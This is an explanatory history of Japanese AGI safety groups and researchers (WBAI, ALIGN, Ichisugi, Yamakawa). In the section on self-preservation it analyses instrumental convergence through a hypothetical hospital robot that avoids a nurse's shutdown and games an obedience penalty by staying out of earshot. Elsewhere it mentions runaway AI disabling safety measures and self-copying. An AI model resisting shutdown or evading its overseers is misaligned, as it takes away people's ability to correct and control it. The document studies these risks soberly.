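# AGI Safety Research Communities in Japan

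## Who the groups are and how to tell borrowed ideas from independent ones

Research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Japan comes from a small circle of researchers who want to build AGI and also write about how people might control it, survive it or live beside it. The circle formed around a series of open seminars on brain-inspired AI that began in December 2013. In August 2015 it gained a non-profit, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), which supports research on human-like AI modelled on the whole brain (Arakawa and Yamakawa, 2016, *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative*). Groups concerned mainly with safety came later. AI Safety Tokyo, a weekly seminar and reading group, began in January 2023 and works alongside the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a non-profit for research and community building.

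The field is still tiny. In *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* (2026), Koskinen reported that volunteers run most of the groups and that politicians and the public have barely heard of existential risk from AI (a threat to humanity's survival). Koskinen directs AI Safety Tokyo and was asking for donations, so this account may be a little too bleak, but nobody describes the field as large.

### The basic concepts

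An AGI is a system that can learn and solve a wide range of problems, including ones its designers did not foresee. A program that only plays shogi (Japanese chess), even at champion level, is not an AGI, but a machine that learned shogi, then bookkeeping, then a household chore its makers never had in mind would be. Japanese researchers use the term in much this sense. Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise (2014) wrote in *Actuality in the field of artificial general intelligence* that "general" means designed to acquire many skills rather than to do one task.

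A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every cognitive domain. It would have the kind of lead over humans in science, negotiation and military planning that shogi programs already have over the best professional players.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers, its users or humanity intend. If developers want a chatbot to tell the truth, an aligned one does so even when a flattering falsehood would get it a better rating. People disagree about whose intentions count, so two people who say they work on alignment can mean rather different work. Takahashi (2024), in *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, gives two definitions, one from a British government report that refers to the developer's values and intentions, and one from the researcher Tan Zhi Xuan that refers to "our collective interests". Takahashi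 then broadens the term to cover a harmonious society of humans, present-day AI and AGIs.

Much of the English-language worry about superintelligence rests on two theses about the goals such a machine would pursue. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the American computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves from harm, protect their goals from modification and acquire resources. He called these "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) credited Omohundro with pioneering the idea and restated it as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

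A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi forever has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, even though nobody gave it a wish to live. Once switched off, it would calculate no more digits. It also has a reason to keep its goal, because it would stop calculating digits if someone rewrote that goal. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people file tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

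Bostrom also stated the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. For example, a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The two theses are alarming mainly in combination, because they allow for a machine that is very capable, indifferent to people and still motivated to defend itself and gather resources.

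The orthogonality thesis only concerns which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build. Bostrom allowed that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives, but warned that the copying could corrupt them. This matters in Japan because WBAI wants to model AGI on the brain. Bostrom's view contradicts the belief that any sufficiently intelligent machine will be kind, but not the hope that a brain-like machine will share human values.

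### The people

Hiroshi Yamakawa appears in nearly every episode. He trained in physics, earned a doctorate in engineering from the University of Tokyo in 1992, joined Fujitsu's research laboratories, and in 2014 founded an AI laboratory at Dwango, an internet company known for its video site. He lists his more recent posts as chairperson of WBAI, director of ALIGN and principal researcher at the University of Tokyo.

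Yuuji Ichisugi is trying to reverse-engineer the brain at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). His central hypothesis is that the cerebral cortex works as a Bayesian network, a web of variables linked by probabilities. He was also among the first in the circle to write about the hazards of AI. Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015) summarised a talk in which he warned that a runaway AI might disable every safety measure placed on it.

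Naoya Arakawa was a freelancer when he co-wrote the 2014 survey of AGI with Yamakawa and Ryutaro Ichise. He later wrote about WBAI for readers abroad, and was still affiliated with it when Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2025) presented at a Japanese AI conference.

Koichi Takahashi, who chairs ALIGN, is a computational biologist at Keio University and at RIKEN, a national research institute. He builds robots that run laboratory experiments on their own. He also belongs to WBAI.

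Ryota Kanai, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness in brains and machines, founded and runs Araya, an AI and neuroscience company. According to GESDA's *Ryota Kanai* (2025), he earned his doctorate at Utrecht in 2005 and then worked at the California Institute of Technology, University College London and the University of Sussex. It is hard to label a person's ideas "Japanese" when they have trained and worked in several countries.

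These people sit on one another's boards. In 2024 Takahashi named five people as ALIGN's chair, co-founder or directors, and four of them also belonged to WBAI or Araya. Kadoi notes that three ALIGN board members, including Yamakawa, proposed Post-Singularity Symbiosis, a research field concerned with human survival under a superintelligence that people cannot control. Yamakawa also became chairperson of the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, which the AI Alignment Network (2026) opened on 1 January 2026 to organise work on humans and AIs living together. Some of these ties were in place by 2015, when Dentsu-ho reported that Yamakawa, Ichise and the Tokyo professor Yutaka Matsuo were all visiting researchers at the AIST centre where Ichisugi worked.

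So there are fewer independent sources of opinion than organisations. If WBAI, ALIGN and the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter all endorse a view, all three endorsements may come from Yamakawa.

### Two claims about the starting point

In March 2023 a two-day conference in Tokyo brought Japanese researchers together with alignment researchers from the United States and Britain. Its hosts, Araya and the British AI safety company Conjecture, wrote beforehand that AI safety research in Japan and the West had "progressed mostly independently of one another". Fifteen months later Takahashi told a forum on AI governance that Japan had paid "relatively little attention" to the long-term risks of AI, and that Japanese researchers had only a minor presence in alignment.

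These claims are in tension. According to Takahashi, there was not much Japanese research, so there was little that could have developed independently.

The organisers later gave an account closer to Takahashi's. Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* says that people in Japan did discuss AI safety but that alignment ideas had "received very little attention". This fits Takahashi's history of the Japanese debate. Academics and ministries had been drafting AI principles and guidelines since about 2015, but they focused mainly on immediate problems such as bias, privacy and copyright.

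Everyone quoted here had something to promote. The conference set out to bridge a divide, so its organisers had a reason to emphasise that divide. Takahashi called the neglect a "missed opportunity" in a talk introducing an organisation he had helped set up to address it. He also showed the audience his own 2018 paper on scenarios for future machine intelligence, so the neglect was never total. "Relatively little attention" is probably right about the country as a whole, but it could be right even if half a dozen people had thought hard about the subject for years.

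It is harder to say whether those half-dozen thought about it independently. Yamakawa has named the language barrier as one reason for Japan's passivity, since most discussion of existential risk takes place in English. That would suggest their ideas developed separately. But in an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Full Transcript* (2017), he also said that machine translation had made recent academic papers almost completely readable, and he had published in English by 2012. The barrier probably limited the Japanese public's access to the debate much more than Yamakawa's.

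### Four tests of origin

When similar ideas appear in two places, either they spread from one to the other, which historians call diffusion, or people discovered them separately. Four kinds of evidence can help show which happened, though all can mislead: the text's assumptions, whom its author cites, who funded the work and attended the meetings, and whether the author wrote before or after encountering English-language alignment research.

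Comparing the assumptions behind similar ideas can help show whether one was borrowed from the other. Omohundro and Ichisugi (2014), in *Feasibility of the Artificial General Intelligence*, both worried about machines that protect themselves, but for different reasons. Omohundro thought self-preservation would arise from almost any goal unless an engineer kept it out. Ichisugi reasoned that engineers will need to make a robot treat physical shocks as unpleasant, or it will break itself by falling over, and that building this in could lead to a desire for self-preservation. He concluded that designers should make this desire no stronger than necessary and put service to people first.

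The difference is evidence against simple copying, but it does not rule out influence, because a person can pick up a worry second-hand and supply new reasons for it. Matching assumptions do not prove that one author borrowed from another either, since both may have read the same third author. For example, Arakawa and colleagues cite the futurist Ray Kurzweil's book on the singularity, the point at which AI starts to build AI better than itself. The book had been translated into Japanese by 2007.

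Citations seem to be stronger evidence, but their absence doesn't prove that an idea is independent. Ichisugi's two-page paper has five references, none to English-language work on AI risk. His one source on safety is a Japanese engineering article about intrinsic safety, the principle of reducing a hazard at its source before adding guards around it. His argument may well be home-grown, but a two-page paper leaves little room for references, and Ichisugi was not isolated from people who read Bostrom. In the same special session of the conference, Arakawa and colleagues cited a report that Bostrom had co-written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

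However, they cited Bostrom's work for a forecast that engineers might emulate a whole brain by about the middle of the century, and did not discuss his arguments about danger. The citation shows that they knew of one of his works, but not where any later ideas about risk came from.

Borrowed vocabulary is just as ambiguous as evidence of borrowed ideas. In the 2017 interview, Yamakawa argued that a brain-like AI would more easily come to share human values, and gave the example of a childcare machine that must understand a child's feelings. He added that this seemed equivalent to the "value alignment" that the Future of Life Institute discussed. He certainly borrowed the term, but his interest in the subject may be older, because by his own account he had wanted to know since about 1990 how people form their values.

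Funding and guest lists show who had the chance to influence whom. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker from the effective altruism movement, helped to pay for the 2023 conference. One aim listed in the announcement, *Japan AI Alignment Conference*, was to "illustrate the AI control problem to Japanese AI researchers", so the organisers intended to spread ideas to Japan. But they also promised Western visitors "a different set of AI safety thoughts from Japan", and Yamakawa was on the programme to give a talk. The grant therefore doesn't show which way ideas travelled. Japanese funding doesn't show where a group's ideas came from either. The AI Alignment Network lists Yamakawa and the company Bitgrit as the supporters who helped to establish the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, but a group with Japanese backers can still work on imported problems.

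The remaining test is the date of the work. If an author wrote something before any contact with English-language alignment work, direct borrowing can be ruled out. This is hard to establish because contact began long before 2023. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that in about 2011 or 2012 he had answered a survey by Bostrom and others on when AGI would arrive. The bibliography site dblp lists a paper of his in the proceedings of AGI-12, an AGI research conference held in Oxford in December 2012. According to PhilEvents, AGI-12 ran immediately before the first conference on AGI safety and impacts, which was free for everyone registered at AGI-12. An announcement on the Logic List includes both Omohundro and Bostrom among the speakers at the joint event.

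We can't assume that Yamakawa's writing from 2013 onwards was free of contact with outside ideas about AI safety, though none of this proves that he stayed for the safety talks, or that they changed his mind if he did. The same caution soon applies to Japanese AI researchers in general. *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, which Matsuo and Nishida wrote shortly after July 2016, already told Japanese readers about the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the American group that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to work on "Friendly AI".

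Dates alone do not prove whether an idea was borrowed or independent. An early writer may have absorbed it from novels, translated books or conversation, which leave no trace in a reference list, and a later one may have reached it alone. Yamakawa recalled that in the second half of the 1990s he saw the importance of creative intelligence, his term for an idea close to recursive self-improvement (AI that makes better AI). He learned only in the late 2000s that someone else had thought of it "quite some time ago". Similarly, around 1990, when he was working on reinforcement learning (training by reward), he took about two years to hear of Chris Watkins's closely related method.

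If he remembers correctly, he came up with the idea independently, though he was not the first to have it. But he gave this account some twenty years later, to an organisation that campaigns on this subject, and he cited no publication from the time. The date on a 2014 Japanese paper about self-improving AI would not show whether its author had had the idea since 1997 or picked it up in Oxford in 2012.

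## First Japanese AGI safety proposals, 2012 to 2014

Japanese work on AGI safety grew out of attempts to build AGI. Yamakawa's paper for the 2012 AGI conference in Oxford was about how the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, might inspire a machine that can pick out what matters in a new situation. Ichisugi made the safety proposals two years later, in a few paragraphs of a two-page conference paper.

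### How AGI research revived

AI researchers originally wanted to build something close to human intelligence, but most turned to narrower systems when this proved much harder than they expected. Arakawa and colleagues recount that interest in the original goal returned after 2000. Ben Goertzel, a leading promoter of AGI research, co-edited a collection of papers called *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2006, and an annual conference on the subject began in 2008.

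Yamakawa and Ichise organised a Japanese reading group on that collection. They also edited a special issue of the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) to introduce AGI to its members. The issue, JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 29 No. 3* (2014), relied heavily on foreign work. It included an overview by Goertzel, a report on the 2013 AGI conference and an introduction to a mathematical theory by Marcus Hutter. It also included a translated roadmap by twelve authors, *人間レベルの汎用人工知能の実現に向けた展望* (2014), which drew on developmental psychology and proposed seven scenarios as milestones toward human-level AGI.

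Meanwhile, another group was approaching AGI through the brain. Yamakawa told Ono, in *When artificial intelligence surpasses humanity, what will happen?*, that he began talking with Ichisugi and Matsuo in about the summer of 2013. They wanted to know whether progress in neuroscience and deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) had made brain-like AI feasible. Ichisugi had dropped his research on programming languages in 2005 to study the brain. His paper *脳の情報処理原理の解明状況* (Ichisugi 2008) described a model of the cerebral cortex in detail, though he could not yet run it on a computer.

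The three men spoke to about 100 people at the first meeting of the Whole Brain Architecture study group in December 2013. The second meeting, a month later, was on the cortex and deep learning and drew about 250 people, according to a list by Ichisugi (2022) in *第37回 全脳アーキテクチャ勉強会*. Dwango's chairman attended the third meeting and became interested enough that the company set up the AI laboratory that Yamakawa later ran. Koichi Takahashi organised the fourth meeting, in western Japan.

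The meetings up to February 2015 covered topics such as memory, decision-making, emotion and sequence learning. None had safety as its theme. The organisers were trying to work out how to build AGI, and most of the speakers were neuroscientists or machine learning researchers.

The 2014 JSAI conference in Matsuyama included a special session on AGI, where Ichisugi presented his paper and Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise presented a survey of the field. The conference website, JSAI's *大会論文集* (2014), advertised a public event tied to *Transcendence*, a film about a scientist whose uploaded mind grows alarmingly powerful. JSAI also set up an ethics committee that year, as Matsuo and Nishida recorded.

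### A survey with no section on safety

Arakawa and colleagues wrote the four-page survey as a guide for newcomers. They began with the obstacles to AGI. One was the frame problem, the difficulty of finding the information relevant to a decision without spending too long on the rest. Another was symbol grounding, the problem of connecting a symbol such as "cup" to actual cups. They also discussed language and the ability to imagine situations that are not present.

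The survey then covered the main approaches. Some researchers were building cognitive architectures, which combine functions such as memory and planning in one system. Others were teaching robots to develop as infants do, or working on machine learning, language or models of the brain. The survey described Japan as having an advantage in robotics and predicted that giving AGI a body would speed up its development.

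Hutter's approach was the most abstract. His ideal agent considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives a program that is *n* bits long a weight of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward under these weights. No real computer can do this calculation, but the theory gives a precise definition of perfect general intelligence.

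Arakawa and colleagues also discussed when AGI might arrive. They cited Bostrom and Anders Sandberg's brain emulation forecast, as well as Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who had found that experts keep predicting AGI a few decades ahead, regardless of when they make the prediction. Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Sotala at the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The survey therefore drew on work from two of the main centres of AI risk research, but only to discuss when AGI might arrive.

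The survey had no section on safety and did not mention that anyone considered AGI dangerous. This doesn't show a belief that AGI was safe, since the survey had only four pages and was meant to recruit colleagues to a field that many researchers considered hopeless.

### Ichisugi's proposals

Ichisugi wanted AGI for economic reasons. Japan's population was ageing and its birth rate was low, so he hoped machines could take over work that only people could then do. He thought copying the overall design of the brain was a promising way to build them. He tried to predict how an artificial brain would behave by comparing it with a natural one.

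He expected it to be about as good as a person at discovering knowledge and solving problems. He argued that a machine modelled on human brains would not have unlimited abilities, because human brains do not. If it had a robot body and grew up among people, it would also acquire common sense in the same order as they do, starting with facts such as that colliding objects make a noise.

However, an artificial brain would not have a person's biological limits. With enough money for hardware, its speed of thought and its memory could exceed a person's by any amount. Ichisugi was more worried that it would have no lifespan and could easily modify and copy itself. He called these sources of serious danger but did not explain why. They would remove limits that apply to human tyrants, who grow old and die and can't rewrite their own brains or copy themselves.

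His proposals start with the machine's motives. Evolution gave animals emotions and desires that help them leave offspring, but engineers don't need to copy these. They can design the reward system, which determines what the machine finds pleasant or unpleasant, so that it feels pleasure when it does its intended work well. The same system would contain the robot's aversion to physical shocks. He wanted designers to keep this aversion weak and rank it below service to people.

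Ichisugi also discussed intrinsic safety, giving the example of keeping a machine's kinetic energy low. A light, slow robot arm can't hit anyone very hard, even if its sensors fail and someone has left the safety gate open. He argued that robots on the market should likewise have no more ability to move, learn and reason than they need, so on this view a robot that folds laundry should not be able to learn chemistry.

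He also wanted governments to treat highly intelligent robots as potential hazardous goods and weapons, and to regulate their development, manufacture and possession. He intended this to reduce both accidents, such as breakdowns and machines running out of control, and deliberate misuse.

The concern with misuse covers a risk that his other proposals do not address. A reward system that puts service to people first would not stop a burglar from using a robot, and might make the robot more likely to help him. Restricting who may own a robot would at least make it harder for a burglar to get one.

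### Does self-preservation have to be built in?

Ichisugi advised keeping an AI's desire for self-preservation weak. This is enough only if the desire comes from what engineers put in. Engineers have a harder job if Omohundro is right that almost any goal produces it.

Suppose a hospital robot earns one point for each box of medicine it delivers. Its designers follow Ichisugi's advice and add a small penalty, a tenth of a point, for each physical shock. The robot still has 40 deliveries to make when a nurse comes to switch it off at noon. If it lets her, it earns nothing more. If it avoids her by taking a back corridor, it misses five deliveries but still earns 35 points. A robot that plans ahead to maximise its points will take the back corridor.

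The shock penalty doesn't affect this decision. If the designers cut it to zero, the robot would still be choosing between 35 points and none. Giving service more weight doesn't help either. If each delivery is worth ten points, the robot gains 350 by dodging the nurse.

Ichisugi could reply that obeying the nurse is part of serving people. The designers might then deduct 100 points whenever the robot ignores an order, so it would no longer gain by dodging her. But this is a different measure from keeping self-preservation weak, and it is hard to get right. The robot could avoid the penalty by staying out of earshot, because an order it didn't hear wouldn't count as ignored.

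Ichisugi's reasoning works better for a less sophisticated machine. A robot that can't foresee the consequences of falling downstairs needs something like pain to keep it away from the edge, but one that can foresee them doesn't, because it knows it couldn't deliver medicine if it broke. The two men may therefore both be right about different kinds of machine. Unfortunately, an AGI would presumably be the second kind. Ichisugi himself described the basal ganglia, one of the brain structures he wanted to imitate, as helping to make decisions that maximise expected reward.

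Omohundro's argument also applies only if the robot understands what the switch does, gives weight to points it will earn later in the day, and has some way of avoiding the nurse. If it considers only its next delivery, and the detour would take longer than that, it has no reason to take the detour. Intrinsic safety could help here, because a robot with the minimum ability to reason might be unable to form the plan.

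By 2015 Yamakawa, the leader of the Japanese circle, was familiar with Omohundro's argument. He told Ono that he considered it important, and gave the example of an AI whose only goal is to win at chess. The AI can't accumulate knowledge once someone has turned it off, so it might copy itself over the internet or seek more computing power. Nothing in Ichisugi's paper suggests that he had considered the argument a year earlier.

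### Can an AGI have only the abilities it needs?

Intrinsic safety is easiest to apply when engineers know what a machine is for. They can work out how much force a laundry robot needs and fit a motor that can't exceed it. An AGI has to handle problems its designers did not foresee, so they can't work out in advance how much learning and reasoning it needs. Intelligence also has no unit like the joule, so it is hard to say when a robot has too much.

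This objection is serious but not decisive. Ichisugi was writing about robots on the market, so a company might build a general system in its laboratory and sell restricted versions. It could also restrict capabilities other than the range of tasks. An AGI that thinks at human speed, can't change its own code and has no network connection would still be general, but it would lack some of the features that worried Ichisugi most.

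His idea of generality was also fairly modest. In a footnote he stressed that the brain specialises in the real environment and cannot adapt to just any environment. He still held something like this view a decade later. Ichisugi, Takahashi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *強化学習で行動・推論・対話の制御プログラムを獲得する脳型AGIアーキテクチャの設計* that the first AGI humanity needs is one that can do a job about as well as a person after being taught how, rather than one that solves problems people can't. A company could aim for that level of ability without trying to go beyond it.

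Competition may push developers past the minimum ability. If one company sells a robot with only that ability and its rival sells a cleverer one at the same price, most customers will buy the cleverer one. Countries face the same pressure. Yamakawa told Ono that Japan must avoid being left behind in AI, and pointed out that Google's research budget was thought to exceed a trillion yen. Someone who believes this will find it hard to ask Japanese companies to hold back alone.

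Ichisugi's call for regulation is a partial answer, because a legal limit would bind every company that sells in the country. But he did not say who should set the limit or how inspectors should measure it, and a Japanese law would not bind a laboratory in California. Rules on possession are also harder to enforce for AI than for explosives, because an artificial brain can easily copy itself, a danger Ichisugi himself listed. His proposals are better suited to robots, which have to be manufactured and stored, than to software that runs on other people's computers.

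### Where Ichisugi's ideas came from

Ichisugi cites only one source on safety, the article on intrinsic safety. Masao Mukaidono, a Japanese specialist in machine safety, published it in a trade journal for inspection engineers in June 2013. Ichisugi's other references are about the brain or machine learning, and include a paper by the Canadian deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

Ichisugi could not have got his ideas from *Superintelligence*, the book in which Bostrom presented the case for AI risk to a wide audience, because his paper predates the book's publication in July 2014. A survey by Arakawa and colleagues cites Ichisugi's paper and describes the JSAI journal's 1 May issue as still in press, so the survey was finished before the book came out. Ichisugi could still have drawn on earlier English-language work. Omohundro's paper on drives and Bostrom's article on instrumental convergence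 were both available by 2012, and Yamakawa could have mentioned either to him.

The best evidence of independence comes from March 2008, more than five years before the study group, when Ichisugi was already thinking about safety. He argued that engineers could design an intelligent machine from parts they understood, rather than build enormous neural networks and hope that intelligence would emerge. He reasoned that a machine with the same functions as the brain might therefore be controllable and safe. His technical report also had a section on safety problems, though it shared a single page with sections on social problems and on when the technology would be ready.

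Omohundro's paper was only a few months old by then, and Ichisugi's argument doesn't resemble it. Ichisugi thought like an engineer who expects to control a machine because he knows how it works. The 2014 paper takes the same approach throughout, treating dangerous properties as things to reduce at the design stage.

Ichisugi probably reached his proposals without help from the English-language literature on AI risk, but the idea behind them, intrinsic safety, is international. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz popularised it in the late 1970s with the slogan "What you don't have, can't leak", and the international standard for machine safety, ISO 12100, puts inherently safe design before guards and warnings. Ichisugi's contribution was to apply the idea to learning and reasoning.

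### What Ichisugi wrote about safety afterwards

Ichisugi returned to the subject in a 2015 talk, which Dentsu-ho summarised. He said that in the short term AI was only a tool and could not wipe out humanity, but people might use it for crime, weapons or world domination. His medium-term worry was that a runaway AI might disable its safety measures. This is a good argument for intrinsic safety, since a machine can disable a safety measure more easily than it can use an ability it never had.

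He also considered whether AI might one day take humanity's place if humanity degenerated or died out. He thought AI was poorly suited to this because artificial things lack the resilience of living organisms and would probably perish. He concluded that people had to continue to master AI and use it themselves.

Ichisugi said little about safety in his later talks. In November 2022, in *脳全体のアーキテクチャと対応付けたAGI研究*, he urged AI researchers to reproduce the brain regions that handle emotion and motivation. He did not mention safety, although eight years earlier he had treated the design of motivation as a safety problem. In the 2025 slides, safety appears in a list of research topics that he took from an American AI association. He also complained that large language models are vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts that get them to break their rules) because they have not accurately learned what is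 bad.

One example in those slides is relevant to his disagreement with Omohundro. Ichisugi and colleagues described an AGI design that learns reusable routines, such as putting up a ladder, which helps with changing a light bulb, cutting a branch or fetching something from a high shelf. It also learns to finish each routine in a way that leads to high rewards later. These abilities are the ingredients of instrumental convergence. A machine that can learn that ladders are useful for many goals could presumably learn the same about staying switched on. Ichisugi did not draw that conclusion. He planned to retire at the end of the 2025 financial year.

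## The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative and its foreign contacts, 2014 to 2017

The study group on brain-inspired AI led to a company laboratory and a non-profit within two years of its first meeting. Yamakawa ran both and became the group's main voice on the risks of AGI.

### A company laboratory and a non-profit

Dwango opened its AI laboratory in October 2014. The company had staged matches between professional shogi players and computer programs since 2010. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that Dwango's chairman started thinking about a laboratory as he watched the professionals find it harder to win. Dwango treated the laboratory as a long-term investment rather than a source of profit. Its small teams worked on AGI, including a project on "intuitive physics", the rough understanding of objects that a child starts to develop from birth.

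WBAI followed in August 2015, with Yamakawa as chair and Matsuo and Koichi Takahashi as his deputies. It promotes the whole brain architecture approach to building AGI, which is to make a software module for each part of the brain and connect the modules the way those parts are connected. Dwango's laboratory supported WBAI and was one of the developers that WBAI hoped to attract. In slides for a Kobe University lecture in January 2017, Yamakawa gave a target of 10,000 engineers.

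WBAI wanted people to see it as independent and open. When the *Nikkei* newspaper presented it as a joint project of Dwango, the University of Tokyo and others, WBAI published a correction, an excerpt of which survives on Hatena Bookmark, a Japanese link-sharing site. WBAI explained that it had its own board and separate accounts. It also objected to a line about opening its AI to research participants, because readers might think nobody else would have access, whereas its policy was to make its technology fully public.

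Much of the early work was educational. The circle held 16 seminars between December 2013 and October 2016, and about 200 people came to each. WBAI also ran hackathons, where programmers build something in a few days. At the second, in October 2016, participants received a simple brain-like program connected to a virtual world and could make whatever they liked with it. Arakawa and Yamakawa also mention teaching materials and software platforms. One platform, Life in Silico, was a virtual world in which an AI could learn by acting. Yamakawa described it as a simulator for the thousand days in which an AI grows to the age of three.

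WBAI is still active in 2026, though on a small scale. Yamakawa (2026), in *[Deadline Extended] WBAI Incentive Award 2026*, invited nominations for a prize of 50,000 yen (a few hundred dollars) and announced an eleventh symposium for the summer or autumn. The two 2025 winners he listed work at universities in France and the United States.

### Who should own AGI

In April 2017 Yamakawa gave the Future of Life Institute a statement of WBAI's vision, mission and values. The vision was a world where AI exists in harmony with humanity. The mission was to promote open development of the whole brain architecture, so that human-friendly AGI would become "a public good for all of mankind". The values were "Study, Imagine and Build", which meant spreading expertise, talking to the public and creating AGI through open collaboration.

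Yamakawa thought that AGI should belong to everyone and that copying the brain would help achieve this. Researchers who design their own architectures find it hard to combine their work. The brain gives them a common plan, and neuroscientists are gradually filling in its details, so many developers could write modules separately and still expect them to fit together. He argued that with so many contributors, AGI would be unlikely to become "someone's" project.

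The last step is the weakest, because the finished machine could be privately owned even if its parts are public. Thousands of programmers wrote the operating system Linux and nobody owns it, but companies have built closed and very profitable products on top of it. A company could do the same with an open artificial brain by adding the last few modules in private. Yamakawa's slides even advertised that companies could use WBAI's work in-house to become more competitive, which was a sensible way to win sponsors.

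Open development also makes it harder to know when an AGI is finished. Yamakawa wrote on one slide that people might suddenly notice that AGI was complete. He had told Ono something similar in 2015, when he hoped for a "soft Singularity" that people would notice only once it was over, perhaps because more of them were living without working. A gradual change would be easier on workers, but if nobody notices that an AGI is complete, its developers won't know to test it before it can do harm.

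### Extinction and coexistence

In the interview with Ono, before WBAI's founding, Yamakawa already took extreme risks seriously. He credited Bostrom with the view that people must design an AI's values and contain it properly, and agreed that they should work out how to control AI before it surpasses them. He also discussed Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who predicted a devastating war between people who want to build godlike machines and people who put human survival first. Yamakawa thought this prediction unrealistic because it assumed that a superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity, but he added that the possible damage was too large to ignore completely.

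His own proposal was to give advanced AI two top-level goals, the happiness of all and the survival of humanity. He expected these to conflict. People might be happier in a uniform and harmonious society, but a uniform population is easier to wipe out, just as a single blight can more easily destroy a field planted with one variety of potato. Diversity protects the species but can be uncomfortable for the people who have to be different. He hoped that AI would find the right balance.

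In July 2015 he named the society he had in mind EcSIA, an "ecosystem of shared intelligent agents". He described it in Japanese as a society in which AI eases the conflict between the two goals. Many kinds of AI, held as common property, would form an ecosystem with human beings, some of whom would be augmented. People could not fully understand this ecosystem, but they would control it loosely, and everyone would share in the wealth it produced.

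In the English version, the full Future of Life Institute interview, the balancing happens "under the purview of a superintelligence", whereas the Japanese text in Yamakawa's slides mentions only AI. The institute's shortened version of the interview, *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), replaces "purview" with "support", which makes the superintelligence sound like an assistant rather than a ruler. A translator or an editor may have chosen any of these words, so they are weak evidence of Yamakawa's politics.

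By 2017 his main worry was the number of people who could destroy humanity. He compared a large field of people carrying bamboo spears, who could never kill everyone, to a small room of people carrying bombs, and argued that technology was moving humanity from the field to the room. Ten people in the room might watch and trust one another, but ten billion could not. In his view, AI made this worse by helping more people develop dangerous weapons, and would make it worse still if AIs started making such decisions themselves.

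Yamakawa suggested calculating a "half-life" for humanity, the time it would take for its chance of survival to fall to one half. He gave no formula, but a simple one follows from his description. If *N* people can each destroy humanity, and each independently has a small chance *p* of doing so in any year, the half-life is about 0.69/(*Np*) years. If *p* is one in a billion, the half-life is 69 million years with ten such people and 69 years with ten million. Yamakawa warned that the calculation becomes complicated once some people try to stop the others.

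This argument is hard to reconcile with WBAI's mission. Yamakawa feared a time when the power to destroy humanity "becomes democratized", but his slides gave the "democratisation of AGI" as the aim of Life in Silico. If AGI helps people make weapons that can kill all of humanity, giving it to everyone increases *N* about as much as possible.

He could reply that a monopoly is dangerous too, but under the formula a single owner would have to be ten million times as dangerous as the average person to pose the same risk as ten million people with AGI. If each of them had a one in a billion chance of destroying humanity each year, the owner would need a one in a hundred chance. The better defence of openness is that the formula counts only extinction. It leaves out tyranny and a world in which one company keeps all the benefits, which WBAI was founded partly to prevent. Yamakawa also expected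 AIs to monitor other AIs, and international organisations, governments and companies to control the technology together. If they succeeded, people could share AGI's benefits without each having unrestricted use of it, but this would be much less open than publishing the code.

Yamakawa rejected the view that safety research was premature, because he did not think there would be much time to do it. WBAI's official goal was to achieve AGI by around 2030. Kurzweil expected AI to take 16 years to go from matching one person to matching all of humanity, but Yamakawa thought it might take days or months, because the first AGIs could work around the clock as AI researchers.

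In the 2017 interview, Yamakawa also said, as "a very personal view", that what deserves to last is "surviving intelligence", which need not be human. Intelligence might spread through space as AI, as genetically modified beings or even as microbes that later evolve intelligence. If people took this as humanity's purpose, he argued, existential risk would fall dramatically. But it would fall only because the definition of success had changed, and people on Earth would be no safer. Yamakawa admitted that his scenario "literally means that we will be abandoning humanity", although two years earlier he had made humanity's survival one of AI's two highest goals.

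### Japanese guidelines, including one for AI itself

Several Japanese groups were discussing AI and society by then. Takahashi was involved in two of them, the AI Society Meeting and Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility, which brought in philosophers, lawyers and economists. Yamakawa's January 2017 slides listed Japanese groups beside the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Japan's Cabinet Office included the same three organizations in a list of foreign initiatives, so officials as well as researchers knew where to find the English-language debate about extreme risks.

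In 2016, an expert group at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications proposed eight principles for AI developers: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. The ministry held an international forum in Tokyo in March 2017 to discuss them, and guests included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute. Yamakawa suggested a network kill switch to limit the autonomy of cloud-based AI. In July 2017, the ministry's experts, including Takahashi, published draft guidelines for international discussion. They added a principle of collaboration and kept the guidelines non-binding.

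A kill switch makes sense for a system on one company's servers, but it would do little to stop an AGI that volunteers had developed in public, because anyone could run a copy on a computer outside the network. Yamakawa had mentioned the problem of copies to Ono two years earlier.

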